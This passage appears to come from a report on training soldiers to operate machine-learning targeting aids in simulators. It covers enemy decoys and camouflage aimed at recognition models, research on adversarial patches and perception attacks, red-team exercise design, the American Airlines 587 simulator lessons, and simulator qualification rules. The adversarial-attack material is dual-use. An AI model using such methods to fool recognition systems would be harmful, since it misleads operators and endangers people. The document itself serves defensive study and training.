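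Reconstructing recorded scenes, as Lindström and colleagues did, gives the gunner a little more freedom. *UniSim* (2023) uses a newer version of this approach and reports a smaller gap between simulation and reality than LiDARsim, both when detectors are trained on simulated scans and when detectors trained on real scans are tested on simulated ones. But the renderings get worse away from the original route. Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car two meters sideways, much less than a tank moves to reach a better position, and BEVFormer's agreement score fell from 77 to 60. Some of that drop may come from the change of view itself.

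Lindström and colleagues recommend adapting the recognition model to rendered pictures. After they included such pictures in FCOS3D's training, its score on rendered copies rose from 13.5 to 23.5 percent, while its score on real images fell only from 32.2 to 31.2 percent. For operator training, this is acceptable only if the military also puts the adapted model in the weapon, because otherwise trainees would practise with a model they will never use in combat.

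Replay avoids the rendering gap, so it would suit dusk and rain in the example. Running the model on rendered imagery makes more sense where overlap is high and trainees need freedom to move.

### Failures nobody has recorded yet

A team can't check whether the simulator reproduces the model's real failures until it has recorded some. Once it has those recordings, though, it could replay them instead, and the simulator would add little.

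A few failures recorded in the field can support many simulated ones. If a renderer reproduces the model's failures on partly hidden tanks at 800 and 1,500 meters, it will probably do so at 1,200 meters, and it can show the tank from many more angles than the recordings do. This inference gets weaker the more the simulated scene differs from the recorded ones. Good results with friendly tanks are weak evidence that the renderer will reproduce the model's failures on an enemy tank with a different engine and exhaust.

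The team can also start with failures in simulation and check whether they occur in the field. If instructors already run the model on rendered scenes overnight to prepare exercises, the team can pick out failures that seem to share a cause and recreate some of them on a range. For example, if the model misses rendered tanks parked next to sun-warmed walls, soldiers can park a real tank next to such a wall in the late afternoon, and the team can run the model on footage from the real camera to see whether it misses that tank too. This costs much less than filming at random, since the team records only the scenes it has a reason to suspect.

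The overnight simulator run won't find failures that rendering errors mask. If the renderer makes every tank too bright at dusk, the run will produce no suspicious dusk scenes, and nobody will go out to film one. The team therefore needs to film some scenes chosen without the simulator's help, including some where the team expects no trouble.

Enemy vehicles remain the hardest to test because the military may have only a few captured or borrowed examples before a war, and during one it learns about many failures only after the aid has missed something. Until the military has recordings of those vehicles, instructors should treat the model's errors on rendered versions as guesses about how it will fail in the field, and teach operators to look for other evidence.

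## Preparing operators for decoys, camouflage and other deception

Many of the failures that a trainer reproduces from test data are accidental, but in war the enemy also tries to cause failures and can choose the conditions. In the earlier worked example, an aid made errors in 5 percent of detections overall, but in 40 percent when targets were as warm as their background. An enemy who moves vehicles only when they blend in this way will raise the aid's error rate to 40 percent.

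Errors that an enemy causes on purpose also occur in groups. If a paint scheme hides one truck from a recognition model, the enemy can paint the whole convoy the same way, and every aid that runs that model may miss all the trucks.

A course that only teaches operators to recognize one disguise would soon be out of date, because the enemy changes its method once somebody notices it. In June 2026, RFE/RL reported that Russia was painting military trucks with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones that hunt vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster that a person can easily see through the disguise, but a model would need retraining on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. By then the Russians could have switched to another pattern, and a truck with black-and-white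 swirls had already appeared.

### Deception in recent wars

China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones, according to *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026). *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes fake air-defense teams along roads in occupied territory. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that half the drones in Russian swarms were unarmed decoys. These decoys carry a lens that makes them look much like armed Shahed drones on radar.

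Armies often combine decoys with camouflage and concealment of real targets. Defense Express's *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported in December 2026 that Russian forces were leaving dummy launchers in plain view near real ones that they had hidden much better.

Other measures change how a target looks to the recognition model specifically. Besides the stripes, Russia has laid tires on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty identifying a plane with tires on its wings.

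An enemy can also interfere with sensors or data. In January 2025, Maurin, who served at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might have captured. The Russians were listening, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it. The call fooled people rather than a model, but it matters for training because checking the trench gave the soldiers away. Operators who learn to consult a second source should prefer one that doesn't expose anybody.

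The evidence on whether such tricks defeat targeting aids in combat is only anecdotal. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Humphreys thinks the stripes may work better than many people realize. A Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, dismisses them in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. Kolesnyk has an obvious reason to sound confident, but he and Humphreys could both be right, because a pilot watching the video can see a striped truck even if the model fails to detect it.

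### What an operator could notice

The most useful way for a trainer to sort deceptions is by what the operator can perceive, because that determines whether training can help.

| What the operator can perceive | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the eye but not to the model | A striped truck that the aid doesn't mark | Training in searching the picture without the aid's boxes |
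| Visible only in a second sensor | An inflatable tank that looks real in daylight but has no warm engine | Training to ask for the second sensor, and a procedure that provides it in time |
| Visible only as an odd pattern over time | Mannequins that never move, or a launcher that stays in the open for days | Records of earlier sightings, and training for the staff who read them |
| Invisible at the console | Slightly altered video, or tampered training data | Better design, and procedures that don't depend on the operator noticing |

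Instructors have to sort the examples again for each weapon and distance, because the same trick can belong in different rows. A gunner may recognize a mannequin at 200 meters but see only a few pixels of it at two kilometers, and a heater inside an inflatable tank may fool the thermal camera too.

Experiments with drivers support the difference between the first and last rows. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 30 people sat in a parked car and watched recorded scenes on its driver-assistance display. When they saw a picture of a printed pattern designed to fool the car, 80 percent said they would take over, but nobody said so for the subtlest altered videos.

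People with technical training do no better when the change is small enough. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared pairs of pictures, one altered and one clean. They identified 94.5 percent of the alterations made by an older method but only 4.2 percent of those made by a subtle new one. If people with this background miss nearly all the subtle alterations when they are looking for them and have a clean picture for comparison, a gunnery course won't teach soldiers to find them in combat.

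Operators shouldn't count on guessing how the model will respond to a strange pattern. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments in which people could anticipate the label a machine had given a manipulated image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to nearly chance level with better controls. Teaching operators to compare the label with other evidence makes more sense than teaching them to predict the model's output.

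Very little research on inputs designed to mislead AI studies people and models working together. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers on such inputs and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people involved. Their search relied on keywords and automatic text comparison, so it may have missed some.

### How often the tricks survive outdoors

Researchers usually develop deceptive patterns on a computer, and many of these patterns stop working in the real world. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) printed patterns that had disrupted vehicle detectors digitally, put them on a jeep and on the ground in the California desert, and filmed from a drone. They found no frame in which the printed patterns worked as intended.

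Commercial systems have also proved harder to fool than research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods for hiding traffic signs from four popular car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method worked (6.67 percent), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent.

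Two tests from 2026 had more success. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns filmed from about 40 and 60 meters up. The patterns cut a detector's confidence scores for vehicles to between 20 and 75 percent of their normal level. The arrangement that worked best in digital tests was not the best outdoors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moved a camouflage pattern from a simulator to a 1:18 scale model of a car, where it worked 66 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the type of detector. It worked less often than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

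The conditions in these studies differed too much to show that deception is getting steadily more effective. Woo and Lee assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, while Wang and colleagues tested cars whose software they could not inspect. Hartnett and colleagues also knew their detectors, but filmed mostly from about 120 meters. An enemy will usually know less about a weapon's model than Woo and Lee assumed, unless it captures a drone with the model on board.

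A simulator that runs the recognition model on rendered pictures of patterned vehicles could exaggerate the patterns' effect. It is safer to show the operator a realistic picture of the vehicle and script the recognition aid to miss it as often as it did in a field test. Where there has been no field test, instructors should tell trainees that the miss rate is a guess.

The US military is in much the same position. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield remain "largely unknown". Its program Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled systems. According to the military association AFCEA, one stage of the program consists of four exercises over nine months, which will set baseline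 measures for attackers and defenders and include tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

SABER was still adding contractors in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. These public descriptions include plans but no results, and no armed force appears to have published figures on how operators of a machine-learning weapon system performed against a red team.

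### What design has to do

Engineers have to deal with deceptions that operators can't see, and one useful defense is to make the software consider more than one frame. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested lane-keeping software against bright patterns on the road that look like lane markings. Tracking the lanes over several frames stopped the software from accepting 58.5 to 68 percent of the false lanes.

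Wang and colleagues think so few attacks worked on commercial cars partly because the cars store each sign they detect until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work the whole time the car is approaching. But this memory also makes it easier to plant a false sign, which the car has to detect only once. A targeting aid that stored every target this way would likewise be hard to hide from and easy to fool with a decoy. Its operators need to know that a steady box on the screen may come from a single false detection.

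Procedures can cover some of what remains. A commander can require a second, independent source before a strike, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

### An exercise with a red team

The study of false lane markings also tested whether people notice the deception, and its results show why an exercise needs some runs without deception. Participants supervised recorded drives and flagged anything abnormal. They flagged about 15 percent of the deceptions on a wet road and 20 percent on a clear day, but they also flagged something in 14 percent of the clear-day drives without deception. Much of what looked like detection may therefore have been general suspicion. The comparison is rough, because in the deceptive drives the study counted only alerts raised while the false markings were in view.

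Suppose a course gives each crew 24 runs, 8 of which contain a deception. The crews know that a red team is at work but not when, how often or with what methods. Three crews might score as follows.

| Crew | Deceptions flagged | Honest runs flagged | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 (100%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 12.5 points |
| B | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 62.5 points |
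| C | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 12.5 points |

Crew A caught every deception, but by this measure it is no better than crew C at telling deception from normal operation. Crew A would have ranked first if the exercise had not included runs without deception. With only eight deceptions per crew, one lucky guess changes the score by 12.5 points, so the results are more reliable for a whole company than for one crew.

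The red team should choose the place, time and method of each deception, since a real enemy would. It should mostly use methods that armies have already used or could afford, and change them once crews learn to recognize them. Some deceptions should come after a long period in which the aid has worked well. Fan and colleagues found in a simulation that a few attacks timed to people's level of trust could do more damage than frequent ones. The simulation had no human participants, but the idea fits what is known about complacency.

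Most runs have to include a second source of information, such as a thermal camera, another drone or a crew with a different view. Using it should take as long as it would in the field, because trainees will check everything if checking is faster. In a few runs, the second source should be unavailable or wrong so that crews practise deciding with what they have.

Simulator runs without deception need to include things that look odd for innocent reasons, such as a broken-down truck that stands in the same place for days or a civilian vehicle with stripes.

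Feedback should cover every run, including those without deception. The instructor should also tell crews whether an error came from the real model or was scripted by a designer, because they will otherwise draw conclusions about the weapon from scripted errors.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Fan and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that people often hesitate to use an AI after seeing a few conspicuous errors. They see this as a limit on deception, since an aid that people ignore can no longer mislead them. That limit applies if the enemy wants the crew to make a particular mistake. But if the enemy only wants to slow the crew down or make them switch the aid off, this hesitation is enough, and a few crude decoys might cause it.

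How readily a crew should suspect a decoy depends on the cost of each shot, so the same crew could be too suspicious with one weapon and about right with another. Suppose 100 drones approach, half of them decoys, and every shot hits. A crew trained to spot decoys lets 40 of the 50 decoys pass but also mistakes 10 armed drones for decoys, so it fires 50 fewer shots. With the $2,500 Ukrainian interceptor drone that Maurin mentions, this saves $125,000, which hardly justifies letting 10 armed drones through. With a $1 million missile, it saves $50 million, and firing at every drone might use up the missiles.

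Suspicion is most dangerous when it is directed at civilians. A crew that has spent a week learning how the enemy disguises launchers as farm trucks may start to mistake ordinary farm trucks for launchers. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained to find military buses shouldn't extend the label to school buses. Operators shouldn't make that kind of error either. Instructors should therefore report wrongful shots at civilians separately, because an average score could obscure them if the crew also correctly ignored many decoys.

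### Keeping the weaknesses secret

A realistic exercise shows everyone present how to fool the weapon. Trainees talk, change units and may be captured, and recordings of the exercise can leak. But if training leaves out the weapon's weaknesses, operators may first encounter them in combat.

The military can reduce this problem by teaching operators what a deception looks like from their seat, but not what causes it. A gunner needs to know that the aid sometimes misses a truck in plain view, and can practise finding such trucks without learning which patterns cause the aid to miss them. For the first row of the table, scripted errors and published photographs of striped trucks are probably enough. A small team with security clearance can test the real model against real objects and give instructors only the error rates and clues they need.

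This makes feedback less informative, because the instructor can point out the truck but can't explain why the aid missed it. Crews may then blame the wrong thing, such as the distance or the light. If knowing the true cause would help operators decide when to check, the military should probably tell them and accept the risk. Telling them gains little if the cause is a subtle pattern that nobody at the console could see.

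Some of this work can be unclassified. DARPA (2025) said that a good amount of SABER research could probably be unclassified between exercises. A training office could likewise develop scenarios and scoring methods with a public recognition model. It would still have to check them against the fielded model in a secure room, because the two models may be vulnerable to different deceptions.

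## Marking where the simulator stops being valid: the lesson of flight simulators

A simulator's validated range is the set of conditions in which someone has compared it with reality. A simulator validated only for clear afternoons will still run when an exercise continues into dusk. The picture stays sharp and the aid keeps marking targets, so neither the trainee nor the instructor can see that the simulator has left its validated range. Airlines have faced the same problem with flight simulators, and one crash shows how a simulator that pilots trusted could have taught them the wrong thing.

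### American Airlines flight 587

On November 12, 2001, an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Japan Air Lines jet and twice flew through its wake, the disturbed air it left behind. The first officer, who was flying, responded to the second encounter by sharply turning the control wheel and pushing the right rudder pedal to its stop. The rudder is the hinged part of the tail fin and swings the nose sideways. He then alternated between full left and full right pedal. Within about seven seconds, the load on the fin reached roughly twice the maximum its designers expected in service, and the fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

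The wake itself had not endangered the aircraft. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the aircraft would have steadied itself if the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any time before the fin broke.

The board gave the probable cause as the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named two contributing factors: the design of the rudder system and parts of American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course in recovering from extreme positions. The staff draft had listed the training first. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) notes that the board reversed the order and that two members voted against the change.

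### What the exercise taught

In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake. After some light bumps, the instructor pressed a button, and the aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the software ignored the pilot's wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. It then gradually restored control over 1.3 seconds. The pilots didn't know that the software was ignoring their inputs, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

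The exercise greatly exaggerated what a wake does to an aircraft of this size. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none estimated more than 60.

Suppressing the controls also taught pilots that full wheel and pedal do very little at first. The simulator didn't reproduce the large sideslip (sideways motion through the air) that heavy rudder use causes, or the sideways force a pilot would feel. The software also made the simulated control cable too stretchy, so the pedals could travel too far. At 240 knots, about the speed of flight 587, the pedal should have stopped at 7.9 degrees, but investigators who tried the exercise in 2002 could push it to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

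Six pilots took part in that test. When they knew the roll was coming, they tried four methods, ranging from partial wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with each method, so a trainee who stamped on the rudder pedal would have seen no worse result.

The NTSB thought the exercise might have given pilots negative training, which leaves them worse prepared than no training would. It wrote that the exercise "could have caused the first officer to have an unrealistic and exaggerated view" of wake turbulence, and could also have taught him to use the controls in ways that would produce a surprising response in a real aircraft. The real A300 reacted immediately and rolled hard to the right. A pilot who had learned that the controls have no effect at first might well have blamed the wake for the roll and pushed the controls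 the other way.

The evidence shows only that the simulator training could have influenced how the first officer used the rudder pedals. A captain remembered a 1997 flight on which the same first officer reacted to a minor wake with rapid, full pedal movements and insisted that the course taught this. The first officer had attended the classroom part of the course in March 1997, but his first simulator session was in November, so the habit may be older than the simulator training. The classroom part also encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control a roll.

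According to Sobie, American said its instructors would not have taught such extreme rudder use, while its pilots' union insisted the crew had flown as trained. Learmount and Warwick, in *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident*, report that American considered its training program irrelevant to the crash and that Airbus blamed the program. All three had an interest in where the blame fell. But the faults in the exercise are well documented, and the NTSB found similar shortcomings at other airlines.

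American had received warnings. In May 1997 one of its managers wrote that the simulators did not accurately replicate the aircraft in some of the program's maneuvers and were "very likely" to give pilots a false sense of confidence. The next month, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote to colleagues about a discussion with American and described simulators as "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles."

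American Airlines' manager of simulation engineering later testified that the rolling and pitching exercises had stayed within the range of valid data, and that the airline had not changed the manufacturers' data tables. Even if that is right, the exercise would still have misled pilots, because its designers had overridden the controls. A simulator can therefore teach the wrong thing even within its validated range, so instructors need to know about its overrides as well as its limits.

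### Where the data end

A flight simulator calculates the forces on the aircraft many times a second by looking them up in tables, using the current sideslip and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). For ordinary flight, the numbers in the tables come from test flights in instrumented aircraft. Test pilots can't safely explore every deep stall or extreme sideslip, so engineers fill in the next part of the tables from wind-tunnel tests of scale models. Beyond that, they extrapolate by assuming that the trend continues.

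A simulator can be badly wrong when it extrapolates beyond its flight-test data. Suppose lift grows in proportion to the angle of attack up to 12 degrees, where the tests end. Software that continues the line will calculate one and a half times as much lift at 18 degrees as at 12. At 18 degrees, a real wing may have stalled, meaning that the air has separated from its upper surface and much of the lift has gone. Pulling back on the controls would make the simulated aircraft climb, but would make a real stall worse.

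The pilot gets no indication when the simulator goes from measured to extrapolated data. The tables supply a number in either case, and the instruments, the motion and the view outside respond just as smoothly to both.

Before the crash, the approval process also did not show where a simulator stopped being valid. The NTSB explains that the FAA, which approves flight simulators, compared them with recordings from real flights, but not at extreme roll or pitch angles. Manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for such maneuvers. The FAA set no limits beyond which a simulator no longer counted as representing the aircraft, and left each airline to check that its simulators could support the exercises.

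### The US repair of 2016

In 2010, Congress required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and upsets, which are unintended extreme positions such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. The FAA concluded that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft well enough for this training, and its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) set new requirements. The agency thought poor simulation may have contributed to some accidents, including that of Flight 587.

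Part of the rule, Flight Simulation Training Device (FSTD) Directive No. 2, covers simulators that were already in use. Since March 12, 2019, airlines have needed additional approval to use them for the new tasks. The FAA estimated that modifying these simulators would cost $72.7 million, and expected owners to earn this back by renting them out for the extra training.

Before a simulator is used for upset training, someone must define its limits. The FAA considers the supplier of the aerodynamic data the best source, but if the supplier has closed or no longer supports the model, the simulator's operator must work out the limits from the original data. The trade group Airlines for America argued that existing data seemed sufficient for upset training. The FAA rejected this argument because, in most cases, suppliers had never passed the limits on to simulator operators.

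The operator then has to test a standard set of upset recoveries against those limits. Airlines may teach other maneuvers, but they must make sure that these also stay within the limits.

During training, the instructor's station has to indicate whether the simulator is still within the range where it should be accurate, whether the aircraft is within its operating limits, and what the trainee is doing with the controls. Information about the controls would help an instructor notice a pilot swinging the rudder pedals from stop to stop. Delta suggested freezing the simulator when a trainee exceeds certain limits, and UPS suggested a warning flag. The FAA left the design to operators and dropped a proposal to require audio and video recording, partly because of the cost.

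The rule also allows for trainees' mistakes. For stall training, the flight model has to extend at least 10 degrees beyond the aircraft's stall angle, so that it still applies when a pilot reacts late. In the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the angle peaked at about 27 degrees, about 13 degrees beyond the stall, after the pilot pulled the wrong way for about 30 seconds. The FAA expects instructors to stop an exercise well before that point.

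Beyond the stall, the model doesn't have to match the real aircraft exactly, because flight tests in that region can be dangerous and an aircraft behaves differently from one stall to the next. If the aircraft tends to roll, the simulator should roll too, but it doesn't matter much whether the simulator rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right. Either way, the pilot has to learn to lower the angle of attack before correcting the roll. An experienced pilot has to judge whether such a model is good enough, since comparing it with recordings can't answer that.

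### Subtle signs and simpler devices

One commenter on the draft rule pointed out that ice in a jet engine often has very subtle effects, while the proposed standard seemed to require more dramatic ones. "Do we risk training pilots to miss looking for the subtle indications?" the commenter asked. The FAA replied that simulators should show only effects representative of the aircraft, and that it did not want operators to add dramatic ones artificially. It also revised an existing icing test to exclude the ice's added weight, after Boeing and others objected that this weight is usually insignificant and that pilots cannot notice it.

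The same risk exists with a targeting aid. Suppose a designer wants to teach gunners that the aid misses targets in bad weather, and sets every such exercise in a blizzard. Gunners will learn to check the aid in a blizzard, but may not think to check it in thin haze, where the picture still looks good to them.

An advanced simulator can also mislead people more than a simple one, because its motion can leave a pilot with a false memory of how a sideslip feels. The NTSB concluded that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for making pilots aware of upsets, "with less danger of introducing incorrect information".

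In 2016 the FAA took the opposite position and generally limited full stall and upset training to the two highest levels of simulator. Lower-level simulators need to move in only three ways, typically pitch, roll, and up and down, so they can't reproduce the sideways motion that a stall may cause. Both positions make sense, because the NTSB was writing about awareness and the FAA about practising a recovery. Likewise, a recorded image of a targeting aid's real failure may explain the problem better than a simulated battle outside the validated range, even though the gunner can't interact with the recording.

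### Marking the range of a targeting trainer

A targeting trainer would need limits for at least five conditions.

| Condition | What the testing team should record | How an exercise could leave the range |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The vehicles it tested, with their camouflage and equipment | The instructor adds an enemy tank that the team never had |
| Distance | The nearest and farthest targets | A crew engages at 3,000 meters when the tests ended at 2,000 |
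| Weather | Rain, snow, humidity and haze, including earlier sunshine | Light haze thickens into fog |
| Time of day | The hours it covered, in each season | An afternoon exercise runs into dusk |
| Sensor setting | Zoom, gain and image processing | The gunner switches to a zoom level that nobody tested |

The trainer has to check combinations of these conditions as well as each one separately. If the team tested tanks only at 3,000 meters at noon and at 1,000 meters at dusk, a tank at 3,000 meters at dusk would pass separate checks for distance and time but still be outside the validated range.

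The comparison with flight simulators is weaker here. Speed, flaps and weight matter in flight too, but engineers can draw much of the validated range for upset training as an area on a chart of angle of attack against sideslip. For a targeting trainer, ten target types, five distances, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three sensor settings already make 2,400 combinations. A test with 400 pairs of real and rendered scenes could cover at most one-sixth of them, with one pair each.

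Engineers can fill many gaps in a flight model because the forces on an aircraft mostly change smoothly. If they measure lift at angles of attack of 4 and 6 degrees, they can calculate it quite accurately for 5. The stall is a sudden change, but they know roughly where to expect it. A recognition model may change its label because a shadow falls across a turret or a tank turns slightly, and nobody has a formula for when this will happen. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model will work between two distances where it tested well as confidently as they can calculate lift between two measured angles.

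The table also leaves out many conditions, such as mud, netting and the direction a vehicle faces. Being inside the marked range therefore means only that the team has tested similar scenes, which is a weaker guarantee than a flight simulator's limits provide.

Expert judgment also fills the gaps less well than it does for flight simulators. A pilot who has stalled the real aircraft can often tell whether a simulated stall is about right. An experienced gunner can say whether a rendered tank looks real, but not whether the recognition model would have missed the real one. The military also can't simply ask a supplier for the simulator's limits, as airlines can, because those limits depend on the renderer and the recognition model together, which may come from different companies.

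Instructor warnings are easier to copy. The simulator already stores the distance, weather, time and sensor setting, so it can compare them with the list of tested combinations while the exercise runs. The instructor's screen could show one color for combinations that passed, another for those between tested points, and a third for those that failed or that nobody tested. The screen should also show when a designer has overridden the aid, as American's software overrode the controls.

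The trainee shouldn't see these warnings during the exercise. The real weapon has no light that comes on when the aid is outside its tested conditions, and a gunner who practised with one might wait for it in combat.

When the third color appears, the instructor can pause the exercise and continue with recorded footage, or return the exercise to tested conditions. American made a similar change after the crash. Its instructors now freeze the simulator once the aircraft is in an upset, discuss the situation with the pilot, and only then hand over the controls. They also no longer tell pilots that the simulated aircraft is taking off behind a heavy jet.

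## Qualifying the trainer: rules from civil aviation and defense

Warnings on an instructor's screen help only if someone has the authority to decide what a simulator may teach. Qualification is the formal approval of a simulator for specified training tasks, based on tests. Civil aviation has detailed rules for it. The US military uses its own process, accreditation, which gives the people who run it much more discretion.

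### How a flight simulator earns approval

The US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), usually called Part 60. Every simulator needs a sponsor, such as an airline or a training center, that is responsible to the FAA for the simulator's condition. The sponsor can hire another company to test and repair the simulator but remains responsible, and must name one employee as the FAA's main contact.

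The sponsor starts with reference data, which must include the manufacturer's flight-test recordings. Each recording comes with the weather, the aircraft's weight and the pilot's control inputs, so engineers can repeat the flight in the simulator. The sponsor then compiles a test guide that lists, for every test, the procedure, the flight recording, the simulator's result and the tolerance, which is the largest difference between the recording and the result that the FAA accepts.

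Objective tests compare numbers. Part 60 describes two ways to test whether the controls feel right:

- An engineer pushes a control, lets go and records how it swings back. The time until it first passes its neutral position should be within 10 percent of the real aircraft's. If the real control takes 0.5 seconds, the simulator's should take between 0.45 and 0.55.
- For hydraulically powered controls, an engineer can instead move the control through its full range in about 100 seconds, then in 8 to 12 seconds, then in 3 to 5. Faster movement takes more force, and the extra force must match the aircraft's within 2 pounds or 10 percent, whichever is more lenient. If the aircraft needs 30 pounds more, the simulator may need 27 to 33.

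It isn't enough to pass at the tested points. Part 60 forbids sponsors to program a simulator so that it is correct only there.

In subjective tests, a pilot qualified on the aircraft flies all the tasks for the level of approval the sponsor wants and confirms that the simulator handles like the aircraft. An FAA pilot then assesses the simulator separately.

If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification that lists the approved tasks, and the sponsor posts it in or next to the simulator. The list can leave out untested tasks, such as training for sudden wind changes. A simulator that fails the sound tests for the highest level can still qualify for the level below. The sponsor needs separate permission to use the simulator in a particular course.

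### How it keeps the approval

Within the 24 hours before each use, the sponsor has to check that the simulator works. It also has to run the objective tests every year, spread over four inspections. The FAA normally repeats its own evaluation every 12 months, and at least every 36. An evaluation takes about four hours. Inspectors spend a third of that time on 8 to 15 objective tests and the rest on flying sample tasks. They can also visit unannounced during a class.

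Instructors log every fault. Nobody may use the simulator for a task that needs a broken part, but other training can continue, and the sponsor normally has 30 days to make the repair. Before putting into use a change that affects how the simulator flies, the sponsor must notify the FAA, wait up to 21 days for objections and rerun the affected tests. When new data about the aircraft appear, the sponsor has 10 days to report them and 45 days to say when it will add them to the simulator, or why it won't. Moving the simulator to a different location also cancels its approval until the FAA re-evaluates it or decides that it doesn't need to.

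A military could copy most of this for a weapon trainer. If the software that simulates haze stopped working, for example, instructors would cancel the haze exercises and carry on with the others.

### Europe's move from levels to features

In the European Union, a simulator's type and level have long determined what pilots may practise on it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) changes this for training on a particular aircraft type and for airlines' refresher training. It entered into force on April 30, 2026, and the main changes apply from April 30, 2028.

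The new certificates will carry a "capability signature", which grades 14 features of the simulator separately. The features include the cockpit layout, the aircraft's systems, handling in the air, motion, the view outside and the weather. Each is graded as specific to one aircraft type, representative, generic or absent. The approach follows guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which publishes its criteria for qualifying simulators as Document 9625.

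The regulation includes a table that translates the old categories into signatures. The following entries for airplane simulators show why a single ranking doesn't work well.

| Device | Aircraft systems | Motion | View outside | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight training device, level 2 | Specific | None | None | Specific |
| Flight and navigation procedures trainer II | Generic | None | Generic | Representative |
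| Full flight simulator, level C | Specific | Specific | Representative | Specific |
| Full flight simulator, level D | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |

Neither of the first two devices is better in every way. A pilot can use the first to learn a particular aircraft's fuel system but not to practise a visual landing, because it doesn't show the view outside the cockpit.

Under the new rules, instructors may use a simulator for an exercise only if its features are good enough for the trainee to learn or demonstrate the skill. They must also follow any restrictions on the simulator's certificate. The regulation still reserves some exercises, such as upset recovery in large airplanes, for full flight simulators. Many existing simulators can get a signature from the table without a new evaluation, and authorities have until October 30, 2029 to replace the old certificates.

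A signature, which grades each feature separately, would suit a targeting trainer better than a single grade. A trainer with an exact copy of the gunner's console and generic infrared imagery could teach gunners to work the controls, but not to judge the aid's labels. However, separate grades could still mislead, because a trainer with a "specific" model and a "specific" camera could produce errors that don't match the real aid's. The match between simulated and real errors would need its own grade.

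### Who approves a simulation in the US military

Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires training for operators. Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), sets the rules for approving the simulators they might train on. The current version took effect on September 17, 2024.

Verification checks that a simulation does what its developers specified. Validation checks how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that use. If the specification requires tanks to always appear five degrees warmer than the soil, a renderer that draws them that way could pass verification but fail validation for training at dusk.

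The accreditation authority is the person or organization responsible for approving a simulation's use, and each military service assigns that responsibility for its own simulations. Other offices may make the final decision on whether parts of the simulation are accurate. In a tank trainer, the Army would decide whether its own tanks are represented accurately and the Defense Intelligence Agency would do the same for enemy tanks, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain.

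The approval needs a written record of the simulation's version and intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data and their dates, the results, and the known limitations. The Department of Defense's Military Standard 3022, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), provides templates for two plans and two reports. The current version is from April 2012.

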